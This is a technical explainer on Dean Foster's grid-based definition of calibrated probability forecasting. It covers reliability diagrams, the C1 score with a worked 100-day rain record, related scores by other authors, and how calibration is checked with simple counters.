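# Foster's definition of calibrated forecasting: how it works, how it is checked and how it is achieved

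## Background: probability forecasts and their track records

A probability forecast attaches a number between 0 and 1 to an event that will either happen or not, such as a 30% chance of rain tomorrow. A forecaster is calibrated if events happen about as often as forecast, at every probability the forecaster uses. For example, it should rain on about 30% of the days with a 30% forecast. Meteorologists, psychologists and statisticians have all measured this property, sometimes under other names (most often "reliability"), and each group has had to decide how close the match must be and which days to count. In *A Proof of Calibration Via Blackwell's Approachability Theorem*, the statistician Dean Foster (1999) allowed the forecaster only finitely many probabilities. The score then depends on how far each probability is from the frequency of the event on the occasions when the forecaster announced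 it.

### From one day to a long record

A probability forecast needs a clearly defined event. The US National Weather Service's *What does "Chance of Rain" really mean?* (2007) defines a 30% chance of rain as a 30% chance that at least 0.01 inch falls at a particular point during a stated period, typically twelve hours. A rain gauge then shows whether that much rain fell. The outcome is written as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not.

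Suppose the forecast was a 25% chance of rain and it rained. Foster and Vohra (2011), in *Calibration*, start from this case and ask whether the forecast was wrong. One day can't settle that, because a 25% forecast allows for rain. A single day can refute only a forecast of 0 or 1, but Foster and Hart (2021), in *Forecast-Hedging and Calibration*, point out that forecasts strictly in between can still be shown to be wrong over time. If a forecaster repeatedly says 70%, and the share of those days with rain is far from 70%, something is wrong with the forecasts. Lichtenstein, Fischhoff and Phillips (1976), in *Calibration of Probabilities*, give the extreme example of a judge who assigns a probability of 0.7 to each of 10,000 independent propositions, of which only 25 turn out to be true instead of the expected 7,000 or so.

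How long does a record have to be? Suppose that the chance of rain really were 30% on each day, independently of the other days. Over 10 such days the expected number of rainy days is 3, with a standard deviation of about 1.4, so 5 rainy days would surprise nobody. Over 1,000 days the expected number is 300 and the standard deviation about 14. The same rate of 50% would now mean 500 rainy days, nearly 14 standard deviations too many, and bad luck is no longer a serious explanation. (Real weather is not independent from day to day. The calculation needs independence, but calibration itself does not.)

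Some forecasting records are so poor that the miscalibration is obvious without any calculation. Foster and Vohra quote the psychologist Philip Tetlock on pundits' forecasts between 1985 and 2005. Optimists gave a 65% probability to rosy scenarios that happened 15% of the time, and pessimists gave a 70% probability to bleak ones that happened 12% of the time.

### The reliability diagram

A track record is usually shown in a reliability diagram, which Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan (2020), in *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers*, describe as the key diagnostic tool for checking calibration. The diagram plots the forecast on the horizontal axis and the observed frequency of the event on the vertical axis. A calibrated forecaster's points lie on or near the diagonal. A point below the diagonal means the event happened less often than forecast, and a point above it means the event happened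 more often. One point from the forecasting website FiveThirtyEight, which Foster and Hart reproduce, represents 107,962 forecasts of 10%. The events happened 9% of the time, so the point is just below the diagonal.

Most of the good examples come from weather forecasting. Lichtenstein and colleagues trace the practice of attaching a degree of confidence to forecasts back to W. Ernest Cooke, Government Astronomer for Western Australia. In 1906 he reported on 1,951 predictions, each with a weight for how sure he was. Of the predictions he marked "almost certain to be verified", 98.5% came true, compared with 78.7% of those he marked "doubtful". The predictions he was surer of came true more often, but nobody can say whether he was calibrated, because his weights were not probabilities that could be compared with these percentages.

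Later forecasters used probabilities. In a 1951 study, eight professional forecasters in Salt Lake City made 1,095 rain forecasts, and their probabilities were too high through most of the range. Lichtenstein and colleagues suspect a natural tendency to hedge, since the public forgives a wrong forecast of rain more readily than a wrong forecast of dry weather. By 1967–68 the US Weather Bureau was doing much better. In a sample of more than 16,800 forecasts for the period immediately ahead, the average difference between the forecast probability and the observed frequency was only 0.03.

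Statisticians usually cite a more abstract definition from Dawid (1982), *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian*, which imagines a long, "conceptually infinite" sequence of weather forecasts. Among the days when the forecast probability of rain was close to some value $\omega$, $p$ is the long-run proportion on which it rained. The plot of $p$ against $\omega$ is the forecaster's empirical calibration curve, and the forecaster is well calibrated if the curve is the diagonal, $p = \omega$. This definition needs only the forecasts and the outcomes, not a "true" probability of rain. Other writers had tried to define a true probability by collecting days that were alike in every relevant respect, but Dawid doubted that different forecasters would agree on which days those were.

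Dawid used the curve in a theorem about what a coherent Bayesian must believe. A coherent Bayesian is a forecaster whose probabilities all come from one consistent distribution, updated each day on what has happened so far. The theorem applies to any infinite set of days, provided that the decision to include each day uses only what the forecaster knows before its outcome. The forecaster must assign probability one to the average forecast and the frequency of rain on those days converging to each other. Dawid thought this was a problem for the theory of coherence, because it obliges the forecaster to rule out being miscalibrated, however strong the evidence in the record, and in practice forecasters often are miscalibrated.

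In a comment published with Dawid's paper, Joseph Kadane asked which finite run of days should persuade a forecaster that miscalibration is occurring, since no finite run constrains a limit. He found Dawid vague on this point. Grading an actual record requires a definition that applies after a finite number of days, whether a thousand or ten.

Foster's paper starts from a procedure that psychologists were already using to check calibration on finite records. They ask a subject for a sequence of probability forecasts, for example of whether she will win the hand of bridge she is playing. They sort the forecasts into ten bins (0 to 0.1, 0.1 to 0.2 and so on up to 1), compute how often the event happened within each bin, and plot that frequency against the bin's midpoint. The subject is calibrated if the plot is roughly a 45-degree line, and the further the plot is from that line, the less calibrated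 she is.

Lichtenstein and colleagues describe the same steps, except that they plot the frequency against the mean forecast in the bin. This can change how well calibrated a subject appears. If she says 0.61 a hundred times and the event happens 61 times, her point falls exactly on the diagonal by their method. Plotted against the bin's midpoint, 0.65, it falls 0.04 below the diagonal.

### Which forecasts count as the same

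A frequency is calculated over a group of days, so every definition of calibration must specify which days count as having received the same forecast. Most of the differences between definitions come from this choice.

Read literally, the definition puts two days in the same group only when the forecaster announced exactly the same number on both, so forecasts of 69.9% and 70% have separate records. That is tolerable if both numbers come up often. But suppose a computer model produces forecasts of 0.7013 on Monday and 0.6988 on Tuesday, and never repeats a number. Each forecast then has a record of one day, on which the frequency is either 0 or 1. For these two forecasts, the distance between forecast and frequency is about 0.3 or about 0.7, however good the model is. Foster and Vohra call the intuitive definition "meaningless when no forecast is ever repeated".

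Dawid's phrase "close to" is one solution. He fixes a tolerance $\delta$ and counts every day whose forecast lies within $\delta$ of $\omega$. With $\delta = 0.05$, a forecast of 0.32 counts towards the points at both $\omega = 0.30$ and $\omega = 0.35$. This is harmless when drawing a curve, but it complicates adding up the errors into a single score, because some days count more often than others.

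Bins avoid most of the double counting, but not all of it. In the psychologists' ten bins, as Foster lists them, neighbours share an endpoint, so a forecast of exactly 0.3 still falls into two. Somebody also has to choose the bins, and the choice can change the reliability diagram. Dimitriadis and colleagues drew diagrams for one set of rain forecasts at Niamey, Niger, using 9, 10 and 11 equal bins, and the three diagrams differed drastically.

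Another option is to group only forecasts of exactly the same number, but restrict the forecaster to a finite list of numbers fixed in advance, called the grid. Some numbers must then repeat over a long enough record, which makes the grouping workable. Foster and Vohra don't regard this as a severe restriction in practice, since many weather forecasters give probabilities to only one decimal place. The National Weather Service's glossary for zone forecasts lists rain probabilities in steps of ten percentage points. But the agency's explanation of rain forecasts includes a map with a 41% chance at Louisville and 43% at Lexington, so the restriction does exclude some real forecasts. Foster chose the grid, using the midpoints of equal intervals as the permitted numbers.

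### Sequences and samples

Each occasion for a forecast is a round, numbered $t = 1, 2, \ldots, T$. In Foster's notation, $f_t$ is the forecast for round $t$, a number between 0 and 1, and $X_t$ is the outcome, which is either 0 or 1. The record after $T$ rounds is the list of pairs $(f_1, X_1), \ldots, (f_T, X_T)$.

A common overall grade for such a record is the Brier score, the average of the squared differences $(f_t - X_t)^2$: a forecaster who says 0.7 on two days, the first wet and the second dry, scores

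$$\frac{(0.7-1)^2 + (0.7-0)^2}{2} = \frac{0.09 + 0.49}{2} = 0.29.$$

A lower Brier score is better. The score depends on both calibration and how well the forecasts separate wet days from dry ones.

In the sequential setting, the forecaster knows all the earlier forecasts and outcomes, announces $f_t$, and then learns $X_t$. Dawid had already required this feedback, but he also assumed that the forecaster had a probability distribution over everything that might happen, and his theorem held only with respect to that distribution. In *Asymptotic Calibration*, Foster and Vohra (1998) dropped the distribution and treated forecasting as a game against Nature, in which the outcomes can be any sequence.

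*Explicit Asymptotic Bounds for Sequential Calibration Beyond $T^{2/3}$* (2026) gives the current rules of the game between the forecaster and an opponent, called the adversary. In each round, the forecaster chooses a probability while the adversary simultaneously chooses the outcome, 0 or 1, and then both choices become public. Both players may randomize and may use the whole history. The adversary may also know the forecaster's method. For example, if the method is to say 0.6 with probability one third and 0.7 otherwise, the adversary can know those odds, but must choose the outcome without seeing which number has come up. If the adversary could see the number first, no method could guarantee calibration.

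The theory lets an adversary choose the outcomes because a method that stays calibrated against every possible adversary also stays calibrated when the outcomes come from a stable climate, a changing one, or a list fixed in advance. Foster and Hart use one definition for this whole range, from sequences that don't depend on the forecasts to ones that do. The guarantee needs no assumptions about where the outcomes come from, and such assumptions are usually the weakest part of a forecaster's case.

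The sampling setting is the more familiar one in machine learning. Someone trains a model, freezes it, and applies it to cases drawn independently from a fixed distribution. Chatterjee and Barber (2026), in *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration*, use the example of a diagnostic system: among all the patients to whom it gives a 70% probability of a disease, about 70% should have the disease. Write $Z$ for the model's forecast on a randomly drawn case and $Y$ for the outcome. The model is calibrated if

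$$\mathbb{E}[Y \mid Z] = Z$$

with probability one. In words, among the cases with any given forecast, the expected share in which the event happens equals the forecast.

This condition is about the distribution, which researchers can't observe directly. They have only a finite sample, and when the forecasts can take any value, each value typically appears only once in the sample. The expected calibration error, or ECE, is the average absolute gap between $\mathbb{E}[Y \mid Z]$ and $Z$ (Chatterjee and Barber use the squared gap). It depends on both the model and the population, so researchers have to estimate it.

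Foster's definition applies to sequential forecasting. He needed a definition under which he could prove the "curious property" that some algorithms can guarantee calibration even when they forecast an opponent's behaviour. His score depends only on the $T$ forecasts and the $T$ outcomes and assumes no underlying population, so two people with the same record will compute the same number, which is the sequence's exact calibration error. Applying the same formula to a test set drawn from a population gives only an estimate of the model's calibration error, and that estimate may be poor.

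## The definition: a grid of forecasts and the frequency at each level

Foster's definition starts with a whole number $m$, which somebody has to choose before the forecasting begins and which determines how fine the grid is. Cut the range from 0 to 1 into $m$ equal intervals,

$$\left[0,\tfrac{1}{m}\right],\ \left[\tfrac{1}{m},\tfrac{2}{m}\right],\ \ldots,\ \left[\tfrac{m-1}{m},1\right],$$

and allow the forecaster to announce only their midpoints. The midpoint of interval $i$ is

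$$M(i)=\frac{2i-1}{2m}.$$

With $m=5$ the permitted forecasts are 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. With $m=10$ they are 0.05, 0.15 and so on up to 0.95. Neighbouring values are $1/m$ apart, so every probability is within $1/(2m)$ of a permitted forecast.

These intervals look like the psychologists' bins, but every forecast is already a midpoint, so nobody has to decide which interval a forecast on a shared endpoint belongs to. Foster uses the intervals to judge frequencies. On the days with a forecast of 0.3, for example, it should have rained between 20% and 40% of the time. He calls the forecasts approximately calibrated if the frequency for each forecast lies in the interval around that forecast.

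### From the record to a single number

A value on the grid, together with all the rounds on which the forecaster announced it, is a forecast level. Foster reduces each level to two numbers. One is its share of all the rounds,

$$I(i)=\frac{\text{number of rounds with forecast } M(i)}{T},$$

and the other is the level frequency, the share of the level's own rounds on which the event happened:

$$\rho(i)=\frac{\text{number of rounds with forecast } M(i) \text{ on which the event happened}}{\text{number of rounds with forecast } M(i)}.$$

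The calibration score combines them:

$$C_1=\sum_{i=1}^{m}\left|\rho(i)-M(i)\right| I(i).$$

The sum in Foster's paper starts at $i=0$, which must be a misprint, because there is no level 0. Each gap $|\rho(i)-M(i)|$ is the vertical distance from a point in the reliability diagram to the diagonal. The shares add to 1, so $C_1$ is the average of this distance over all rounds. A score of 0 means that the frequency at every level equals the forecast. The worst score is $1-1/(2m)$, which a forecaster gets by always announcing the top level for an event that never happens.

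If the forecaster never announced $M(i)$, the level frequency is zero divided by zero. Foster then sets $\rho(i)=M(i)$, so that the gap is zero. Foster and Vohra (1997), in *Calibrated Learning and Correlated Equilibrium*, had set the frequency to 0 instead, and noted that the choice makes no difference because the level's weight is also zero. A program still needs to set some value, because code that follows the formula literally will fail at the first unused level.

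The 1997 paper already uses the absolute gap. In it, Foster and Vohra forecast which of several actions an opponent will take, and they add up the absolute gaps over all the actions. For a yes/no event, their sum counts every gap twice, once for "yes" and once for "no", so it equals $2C_1$. The 1999 paper adds the equal intervals and a way of measuring how far a frequency falls outside its interval.

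### A record of 100 days

Suppose a forecaster uses the grid with $m=5$ for 100 days, with these results:

| Forecast $M(i)$ | Days | Rainy days | Level frequency $\rho(i)$ | Gap | Share $I(i)$ | Gap × share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 20 | 2 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 30 | 15 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.3 | 0.06 |
| 0.5 | 20 | 7 | 0.35 | 0.15 | 0.2 | 0.03 |
| 0.7 | 20 | 14 | 0.70 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |
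| 0.9 | 10 | 9 | 0.90 | 0 | 0.1 | 0 |

The last column adds up to $C_1=0.09$. Three of the five levels are perfect. The whole score comes from the 0.3 level, where it rained too often, and the 0.5 level, where it rained too seldom. (It actually rained more often on the days with a 30% forecast than on the days with a 50% forecast.)

The same number can be reached by counting days. Gupta and Ramdas (2022), in *Faster online calibration without randomization*, restate Foster's score in a form equivalent to

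$$C_1=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\left|\ \sum_{t:\,f_t=M(i)}\left(M(i)-X_t\right)\right|.$$

The inner sum is the number of rainy days implied by the forecasts at that level, minus the number that occurred. Thirty forecasts of 0.3 imply 9 rainy days, but 15 occurred, which is 6 too many. Twenty forecasts of 0.5 imply 10 rainy days, but 7 occurred, which is 3 too few. The absolute differences add up to 9 over the 100 days. This total is the cumulative calibration error, which is the score multiplied by $T$. This form doesn't divide by the number of rounds at a level, so it needs no convention for unused levels.

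A surplus at one level can't cancel a shortfall at another, because the formula takes absolute values before adding up the levels. Otherwise the record would look better than it is, because the forecasts over the 100 days add up to 44 rainy days and there were 47, a difference of only 3. Within a level, errors on different days can cancel, so the score is the same whether the 15 rainy days at the 0.3 level were scattered or all in a row.

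### Deficit and excess

Foster's forecasting rule chooses each new forecast by checking whether past frequencies lie inside their intervals, and if not, on which side. He therefore defines a deficit and an excess for each level:

$$d(i)=\left(\frac{i-1}{m}-\rho(i)\right)I(i),\qquad e(i)=\left(\rho(i)-\frac{i}{m}\right)I(i).$$

The deficit is positive if the level frequency is below the lower end of the interval, and the excess is positive if it is above the upper end. If neither is positive, the frequency is inside the interval. In a step-by-step version of Foster's argument, Carvajal (2009, *Statistical calibration*) notes that the two can't both be positive. Their sum is $d(i)+e(i)=-I(i)/m$, which is never above zero.

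The calibration score can be written in terms of these quantities. The midpoint is half an interval above the lower end and half an interval below the upper end, so

$$M(i)-\rho(i)=\frac{1}{2m}+\left(\frac{i-1}{m}-\rho(i)\right),\qquad \rho(i)-M(i)=\frac{1}{2m}+\left(\rho(i)-\frac{i}{m}\right).$$

The absolute gap is the larger of the two left-hand sides. It is therefore $1/(2m)$ plus the larger of the two brackets. Multiply by $I(i)$ and the brackets become the deficit and the excess:

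$$\left|\rho(i)-M(i)\right|I(i)=\frac{I(i)}{2m}+\max\left(d(i),e(i)\right).$$

Now add up the levels. Since the shares sum to 1, the result is

$$C_1=\frac{1}{2m}+\sum_{i=1}^{m}\max\left(d(i),e(i)\right).$$

For the 100-day record the values are:

| Forecast | Interval | $d(i)$ | $e(i)$ | Larger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0 to 0.2 | −0.02 | −0.02 | −0.02 |
| 0.3 | 0.2 to 0.4 | −0.09 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
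| 0.5 | 0.4 to 0.6 | 0.01 | −0.05 | 0.01 |
| 0.7 | 0.6 to 0.8 | −0.02 | −0.02 | −0.02 |
| 0.9 | 0.8 to 1 | −0.01 | −0.01 | −0.01 |

The last column adds up to −0.01, and $1/(2m)$ is 0.1, so the score is again 0.09. The negative entries are essential because a level whose frequency is exactly at the midpoint contributes $-I(i)/(2m)$, which cancels its share of the 0.1.

Foster is careless about the limit of the score. He says he wants to drive $C_1$ to zero, but then says that $C_1$ converges to $1/(2m)$ if all the deficits and excesses converge to zero. They can't all converge to zero, because they always add up to $-1/m$. But a forecaster can hope to push the positive ones down to zero, and then the long-run score is at most $1/(2m)$. This is enough for his theorem, which states only that $C_1$ will eventually be below any chosen $\epsilon$ if $m$ is at least $1/\epsilon$.

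Carvajal avoids the problem with a score that adds up only the positive deficits and excesses, which gives $0.03+0.01=0.04$ for the 100-day record. His score is zero whenever every frequency lies in its own interval, so it can converge to zero on a fixed grid. It always lies between $C_1-1/(2m)$ and $C_1$. However, a forecaster whose 30% days are rainy 30% of the time gets the same score as one whose 30% days are rainy 40% of the time.

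### The discretization slack

Some of the score may come from the grid itself. If an event is certain to happen every day and $m=5$, the closest permitted forecast is 0.9, the level frequency is 1, and the score is 0.1. Any other forecast gives a higher score, because the frequency is 1 at whichever level the forecaster uses. On any of Foster's grids, the score for such an event is at least $1/(2m)$.

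An event with a constant probability of $k/m$, on the border between two intervals, is just as awkward. Suppose there is a 40% chance of rain every day, independently of the other days. The forecaster can say 0.3 or 0.5, and each is wrong by 0.1. Alternating between them makes the average forecast exactly right, but it doesn't help the score. In the long run it will rain on about 40% of the days at the 0.3 level and on about 40% of the days at the 0.5 level, so both gaps will be about 0.1. (On a short record the score can fall below 0.1 by luck.)

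The discretization slack is this $1/(2m)$, half the spacing of the grid. It is the most that the grid can add to a well-informed forecaster's score in the long run, and often the grid adds less. If the chance of rain is always 30% and $m=5$, the grid adds nothing to the score in the long run, because 0.3 is a permitted forecast. So a score below the slack doesn't show that the frequency of rain at every level is close to the forecast. The 100-day record scores 0.09 against a slack of 0.1, even though it rained on half of the days with a 30% forecast.

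Gupta and Ramdas subtract the slack from the score and replace a negative result with zero:

$$\max\left(C_1-\frac{1}{2m},\,0\right).$$

For the 100-day record, Gupta and Ramdas's score is 0, whereas Carvajal's is 0.04. Gupta and Ramdas apply one allowance to the whole record, so the perfect levels at 0.1, 0.7 and 0.9 make up for the errors at 0.3 and 0.5. Carvajal applies a separate allowance to each level, which makes his score more useful for deciding whether to trust this forecaster's 30% forecasts. The choice matters less for a theorem about the long run, because Gupta and Ramdas's score can't be larger than Carvajal's and so converges to zero if his does.

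### Squared gaps

In their 2011 survey, Foster and Vohra measure calibration with the squared gap instead of the absolute gap:

$$C_2=\sum_{i}\left(\rho(i)-M(i)\right)^2 I(i).$$

They allow any finite set of permitted forecasts, so the values $M(i)$ need not be midpoints. This score is the calibration component of the Brier score. For the 100-day record it is $0.04\times0.3+0.0225\times0.2=0.0165$.

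Squaring gives more weight to large gaps. The 100-day record and a record with a gap of 0.09 at every level both have $C_1=0.09$, but the even record has $C_2=0.0081$, about half the value for the 100-day record. Squaring also makes the slack look smaller. For an event that is certain to happen, the grid with $m=5$ gives $C_1=0.1$ but $C_2=0.01$, though the forecasts are the same.

The two scores constrain each other, because

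$$C_1^2\le C_2\le C_1.$$

The right-hand inequality holds because no gap exceeds 1, so squaring a gap can't make it larger. The left-hand one holds because an average is never larger than the corresponding root mean square. Together they imply that if either score converges to zero, so does the other. Foster and Vohra used the left-hand inequality in 1997 to turn a result about squared gaps into one about absolute gaps.

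They are not interchangeable over a finite number of rounds, however. A guarantee that $C_2$ is at most 0.01 allows $C_1$ to be as high as 0.1, while a guarantee that $C_1$ is at most 0.01 gives the same bound for $C_2$ immediately. Mannor and Stoltz (2010), in *A Geometric Proof of Calibration*, therefore call the squared score the weaker criterion. (They also call it the Brier score, which is confusing, because it is only one component of it.)

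The absolute score also has a technical advantage. In Gupta and Ramdas's form, each term is the absolute value of an average over all $T$ rounds, and the theorem Foster uses in his proof is about such averages. Squared gaps, weighted by how often each level occurs, don't have as simple a form.

The squared score is still in use. In *Proper Calibeating*, Foster and Hart (2026) define it without a grid, grouping rounds by the exact forecast announced. Their formula also covers events with more than two outcomes. With two outcomes, it counts the squared gap once for rain and once for no rain, so the 100-day record would score 0.033. Scores for the same record can therefore differ by a factor of two between papers.

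### Intervals around multiples of ε

Abernethy, Bartlett and Hazan (2010), in *Blackwell Approachability and Low-Regret Learning are Equivalent*, wanted a definition that a computer could evaluate conveniently, and they credited Foster with it. But their version is not quite his. The forecaster may announce any number from 0 to 1, and the definition groups the forecasts around the multiples of a small width $\varepsilon$. A forecast belongs to the multiple $i\varepsilon$ if it lies in the open interval

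$$\left(i\varepsilon-\tfrac{\varepsilon}{2},\ i\varepsilon+\tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}\right).$$

Write $n_i$ for the number of forecasts in this interval and $\rho_i$ for the frequency of the event on those rounds. Their $(\ell_1,\varepsilon)$-calibration rate is

$$C_T^{\varepsilon}=\left(\sum_{i=0}^{\lfloor 1/\varepsilon\rfloor}\frac{n_i}{T}\left|i\varepsilon-\rho_i\right|\right)-\frac{\varepsilon}{2}.$$

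A forecaster is $(\ell_1,\varepsilon)$-calibrated if this quantity tends to zero as $T$ grows. Here $\ell_1$ refers to adding up absolute values, and $\lfloor 1/\varepsilon\rfloor$ is $1/\varepsilon$ rounded down to a whole number.

They describe the term $\varepsilon/2$, which is half the spacing between neighbouring multiples of $\varepsilon$, as "an artifact of the discretization". They subtract it from the score, whereas Foster leaves it in. They add that no smaller constant would allow the rate to reach zero in the limit. This is true in the worst case, because if an event has a constant probability halfway between two neighbouring multiples, the forecast is off by $\varepsilon/2$ whichever of the two the forecaster announces.

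A grid of multiples of $\varepsilon$ produces error at different probabilities than Foster's grid does. With $\varepsilon=0.2$ the multiples are 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1. An event that is certain to happen no longer produces any error before the subtraction, because 1 is one of the multiples, and neither does a constant 40% chance of rain. A constant 30% chance, which produces no error on Foster's grid with the same spacing, now produces an error of 0.1.

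For the 100-day record, $\varepsilon=0.1$ gives a sensible answer. All five forecasts are multiples of 0.1, the sum is 0.09 as before, and the rate is $0.09-0.05=0.04$. With $\varepsilon=0.2$, none of the 100 forecasts falls in any interval. The intervals are open, so they exclude their shared endpoints 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, which are exactly the five numbers the forecaster used. If empty intervals count as zero (the preprint has no convention for them), the rate is −0.1, and it would still be −0.1 if it had rained on all 100 days. Including the lower endpoint of each interval would fix this. A value of $\varepsilon$ that doesn't divide 1 evenly can cause a similar problem at the top of the range. With $\varepsilon=0.15$, for example, the last interval ends at 0.975, and higher forecasts belong to no interval.

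Subtracting $\varepsilon/2$ causes a separate difficulty. Abernethy and colleagues state that their rate equals the distance from the list of weighted gaps $\frac{n_i}{T}|i\varepsilon-\rho_i|$ to the nearest list whose entries have absolute values adding up to at most $\varepsilon/2$. This is correct if the weighted gaps add up to more than $\varepsilon/2$, because the distance is then the amount by which they exceed it. If they add up to less, the distance is zero but the formula gives a negative number. A forecaster with no gaps always has a rate of $-\varepsilon/2$, which doesn't tend to zero, so a perfect forecaster isn't calibrated under the literal definition. Gupta and Ramdas's version replaces negative values with zero, which makes the rate equal the distance.

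Neither problem damages the method that Abernethy and colleagues went on to construct. They set $\varepsilon=1/m$ and have it announce only the multiples themselves, so no forecast ever falls on a boundary, and their guarantee is an upper bound on the rate, which a negative value satisfies. The flaws matter to somebody who copies the definition into software and applies it to forecasts from elsewhere. (The meaning of the symbol also varies: $\varepsilon$ is the full spacing here, but half the spacing in Gupta and Ramdas.)

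### What the grid gains and what it costs

With 5 levels on a fixed grid and 1,000 days, the forecaster uses each level on 200 days on average. The frequency at a level used only a few times is still unreliable, but it hardly affects the score, because 10 days out of 1,000 can add at most 0.01. Abernethy and colleagues likewise note that, under their definition, rarely used intervals can be ignored in the long run.

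Forecasters who already round lose little by using a grid, though their numbers may not be Foster's midpoints. The forecasts 0, 10%, 20% and so on up to 100% don't form Foster's grid for any $m$, because no midpoint is 0 or 1. The formula for $C_1$ also works with those eleven numbers as the levels. Only the intervals at the two ends, and therefore the formula in terms of deficits and excesses, need adjusting.

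If a forecaster doesn't already round, moving each forecast to the nearest midpoint changes it by at most $1/(2m)$. The average gap therefore rises by at most $1/(2m)$ from its value before rounding, computed separately for each exact number forecast. But rounding loses information. With $m=10$, the National Weather Service's forecasts of 41% for Louisville and 43% for Lexington would both become 45%.

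The loss is more serious for rare events. On the same grid the lowest permitted forecast is 5%, so an event with a probability of 1 in 1,000 gets a forecast that is fifty times too high, an error that would matter to someone who insures against floods. The gap is only 0.049, which is within the slack, so the error doesn't show up in the score.

A finer grid reduces these losses but leaves fewer rounds at each level. Suppose again that there are 1,000 days, spread evenly over the levels, and that the forecaster knows the true chance of rain. With 5 levels, the frequency at the middle one has a standard deviation of about 0.035, well within the slack of 0.1. With 100 levels, there are only 10 days at each. The slack falls to 0.005, but the standard deviation near the middle rises to about 0.16, so chance alone produces gaps far larger than the slack. In one of their proofs, Foster and Vohra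 keep the number of steps in the grid well below the cube root of the number of rounds (10 for 1,000 days) so that the frequencies stabilize.

With more than two outcomes, the grid also has to cover more dimensions. A forecast for rain, snow or dry weather consists of three probabilities that add up to 1, so only two can vary freely. Mannor and Stoltz require every possible forecast to be within $\varepsilon$ of a grid point. The number of points needed grows like $1/\varepsilon$ for two outcomes, $1/\varepsilon^2$ for three and $1/\varepsilon^3$ for four.

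No single grid can guarantee a long-run score of zero, because the slack never goes away. Mannor and Stoltz therefore have the forecaster move to a finer grid at the start of each new stretch of forecasts, with each stretch twice as long as the previous one. For a yes/no event, the grid's spacing is inversely proportional to the cube root of the stretch's length, so halving the slack takes a stretch eight times as long.

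## Checking a record: what is computed and which binning artifacts remain

Definitions of calibration differ significantly in how easy they are to compute, so Abernethy and colleagues wanted a convenient one. If the forecaster chooses probabilities from a grid, checking calibration requires only counting.

### Two counters for each level

The checker keeps two counts for each level: $n_i$, the number of rounds in which the forecaster announced $M(i)$, and $s_i$, the number of those rounds in which the event happened. The procedure has three steps.

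1. Before the first round, set every counter to zero.
2. After each round, find the level of the forecast $f$ from $i=mf+\tfrac12$. Add 1 to $n_i$ and, if the event happened, add 1 to $s_i$.
3. For the score, go through the levels once and calculate

$$C_1=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\left|n_iM(i)-s_i\right|.$$

With $m=5$, for example, a forecast of 0.3 belongs to level $5\times0.3+0.5=2$. Step 2 changes at most two numbers, so it takes as long in the millionth round as in the first. Step 3 takes time proportional to $m$, however long the record is. Memory is also proportional to $m$. With ten levels, the checker stores twenty whole numbers instead of a list of a million forecasts and outcomes. A checker who wants a new score after every round can skip step 3, because only one term of the sum changes each time.

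A program can work in whole numbers until the final division, since

$$C_1=\frac{1}{2mT}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\left|(2i-1)\,n_i-2m\,s_i\right|.$$

For the 100-day record, the 0.3 level contributes $|3\times30-10\times15|=60$, the 0.5 level contributes $|5\times20-10\times7|=30$, and the other three contribute nothing. Dividing 90 by 1,000 gives 0.09 again. Whole numbers avoid a rounding problem with decimals. In many programming languages, adding 0.1 and 0.2 gives 0.30000000000000004, which an exact comparison would treat as a different forecast from 0.3.

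The counters are worth keeping along with the score, because the squared score and the versions that allow for the slack use the same two numbers. A later score in Foster and Hart's *Calibeating* also uses them, but averages the squared distance between forecast and frequency round by round instead of level by level.

A checker can also add up the counters of several forecasters, but the pooled record may look better calibrated than any of them is. Suppose two weather stations each announce a 30% chance of rain on 100 days, and it rains on 40 of those days at one station and on 20 at the other. Each station scores 0.1, but the pooled record scores 0 because the two errors cancel.

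### What two checkers have to agree on

Two people with the same record and grid get the same score because they don't have to choose bins, sort the forecasts or break ties. They still need to agree on what the record is, for example which forecast counts if the forecaster revised it during the day.

Standard statistical packages have given different results for the same test on the same data. The Hosmer–Lemeshow test, which medical statisticians often use, sorts cases by their predicted probability and divides them into ten groups of about equal size. It then compares the number of events in each group with the number the model predicts, and a small p-value is evidence against the model. Hosmer, Hosmer and colleagues (1997), in *A Comparison of Goodness-of-Fit Tests for the Logistic Regression Model*, reported the results from six packages for the same 189 births, of which 59 were of low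 birth weight. All six packages produced the same fitted model, but the p-values ranged from 0.020 to 0.159, and only one was low enough to reject the model at the usual 5% threshold.

The packages differed in where they put the boundaries between the groups. Every package needs a rule for this because 189 cases don't divide into ten equal groups. Ties did not cause the differences, because Hosmer and colleagues had removed the ties by adding random numbers to the mothers' ages and weights. The problem remains, and *Goodness-of-Fit Tests and Calibration Machine-Learning Algorithms for Logistic Regression with Sparse Data* (2026) reprints the six results as a warning about the choice of software.

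*A safe Hosmer-Lemeshow test* (2022) compares four ways of forming equally filled groups and finds that p-values vary widely even when the number of groups is the same. One of these methods orders tied forecasts by outcome, with non-events first, so two identical forecasts can land in different groups because their outcomes differed. This can't happen with Foster's counters, because the forecast alone determines the level.

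### A limit that no record reaches

The contrast is sharper with definitions that involve a limit. For a yes/no event, the main definition in Mannor and Stoltz requires that

$$\lim_{T\to\infty}\left|\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathbf{1}\{|f_t-p|\le\varepsilon\}\,(f_t-X_t)\right|=0$$

for every probability $p$ and every tolerance $\varepsilon>0$. The symbol $\mathbf{1}\{\cdot\}$ is 1 if the condition in the brackets holds and 0 if it doesn't, so the sum includes only the rounds with a forecast within $\varepsilon$ of $p$. On those rounds it adds up forecast minus outcome. The forecaster may randomize, so the condition has to hold with probability one.

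A finite record requires only finitely many checks, although there are infinitely many pairs of $p$ and $\varepsilon$. If the forecaster has used $k$ different numbers, an interval can only pick out a run of neighbouring ones, and there are $k(k+1)/2$ such runs. That makes 15 sums to check for 5 different forecasts and about half a million for 1,000.

The main obstacle to checking calibration is that the definition concerns a limit, so no finite record can settle whether it holds. Suppose a forecaster is as wrong as possible for 1,000 days and perfect from then on. After a million days, the bad start contributes at most 0.001 to any of the averages, and its contribution keeps shrinking towards zero. Another forecaster could be perfect for 1,000 days and then forecast a 90% chance of rain every day while it never rains. Every finite record is therefore the beginning of some calibrated sequence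 and also of some uncalibrated one.

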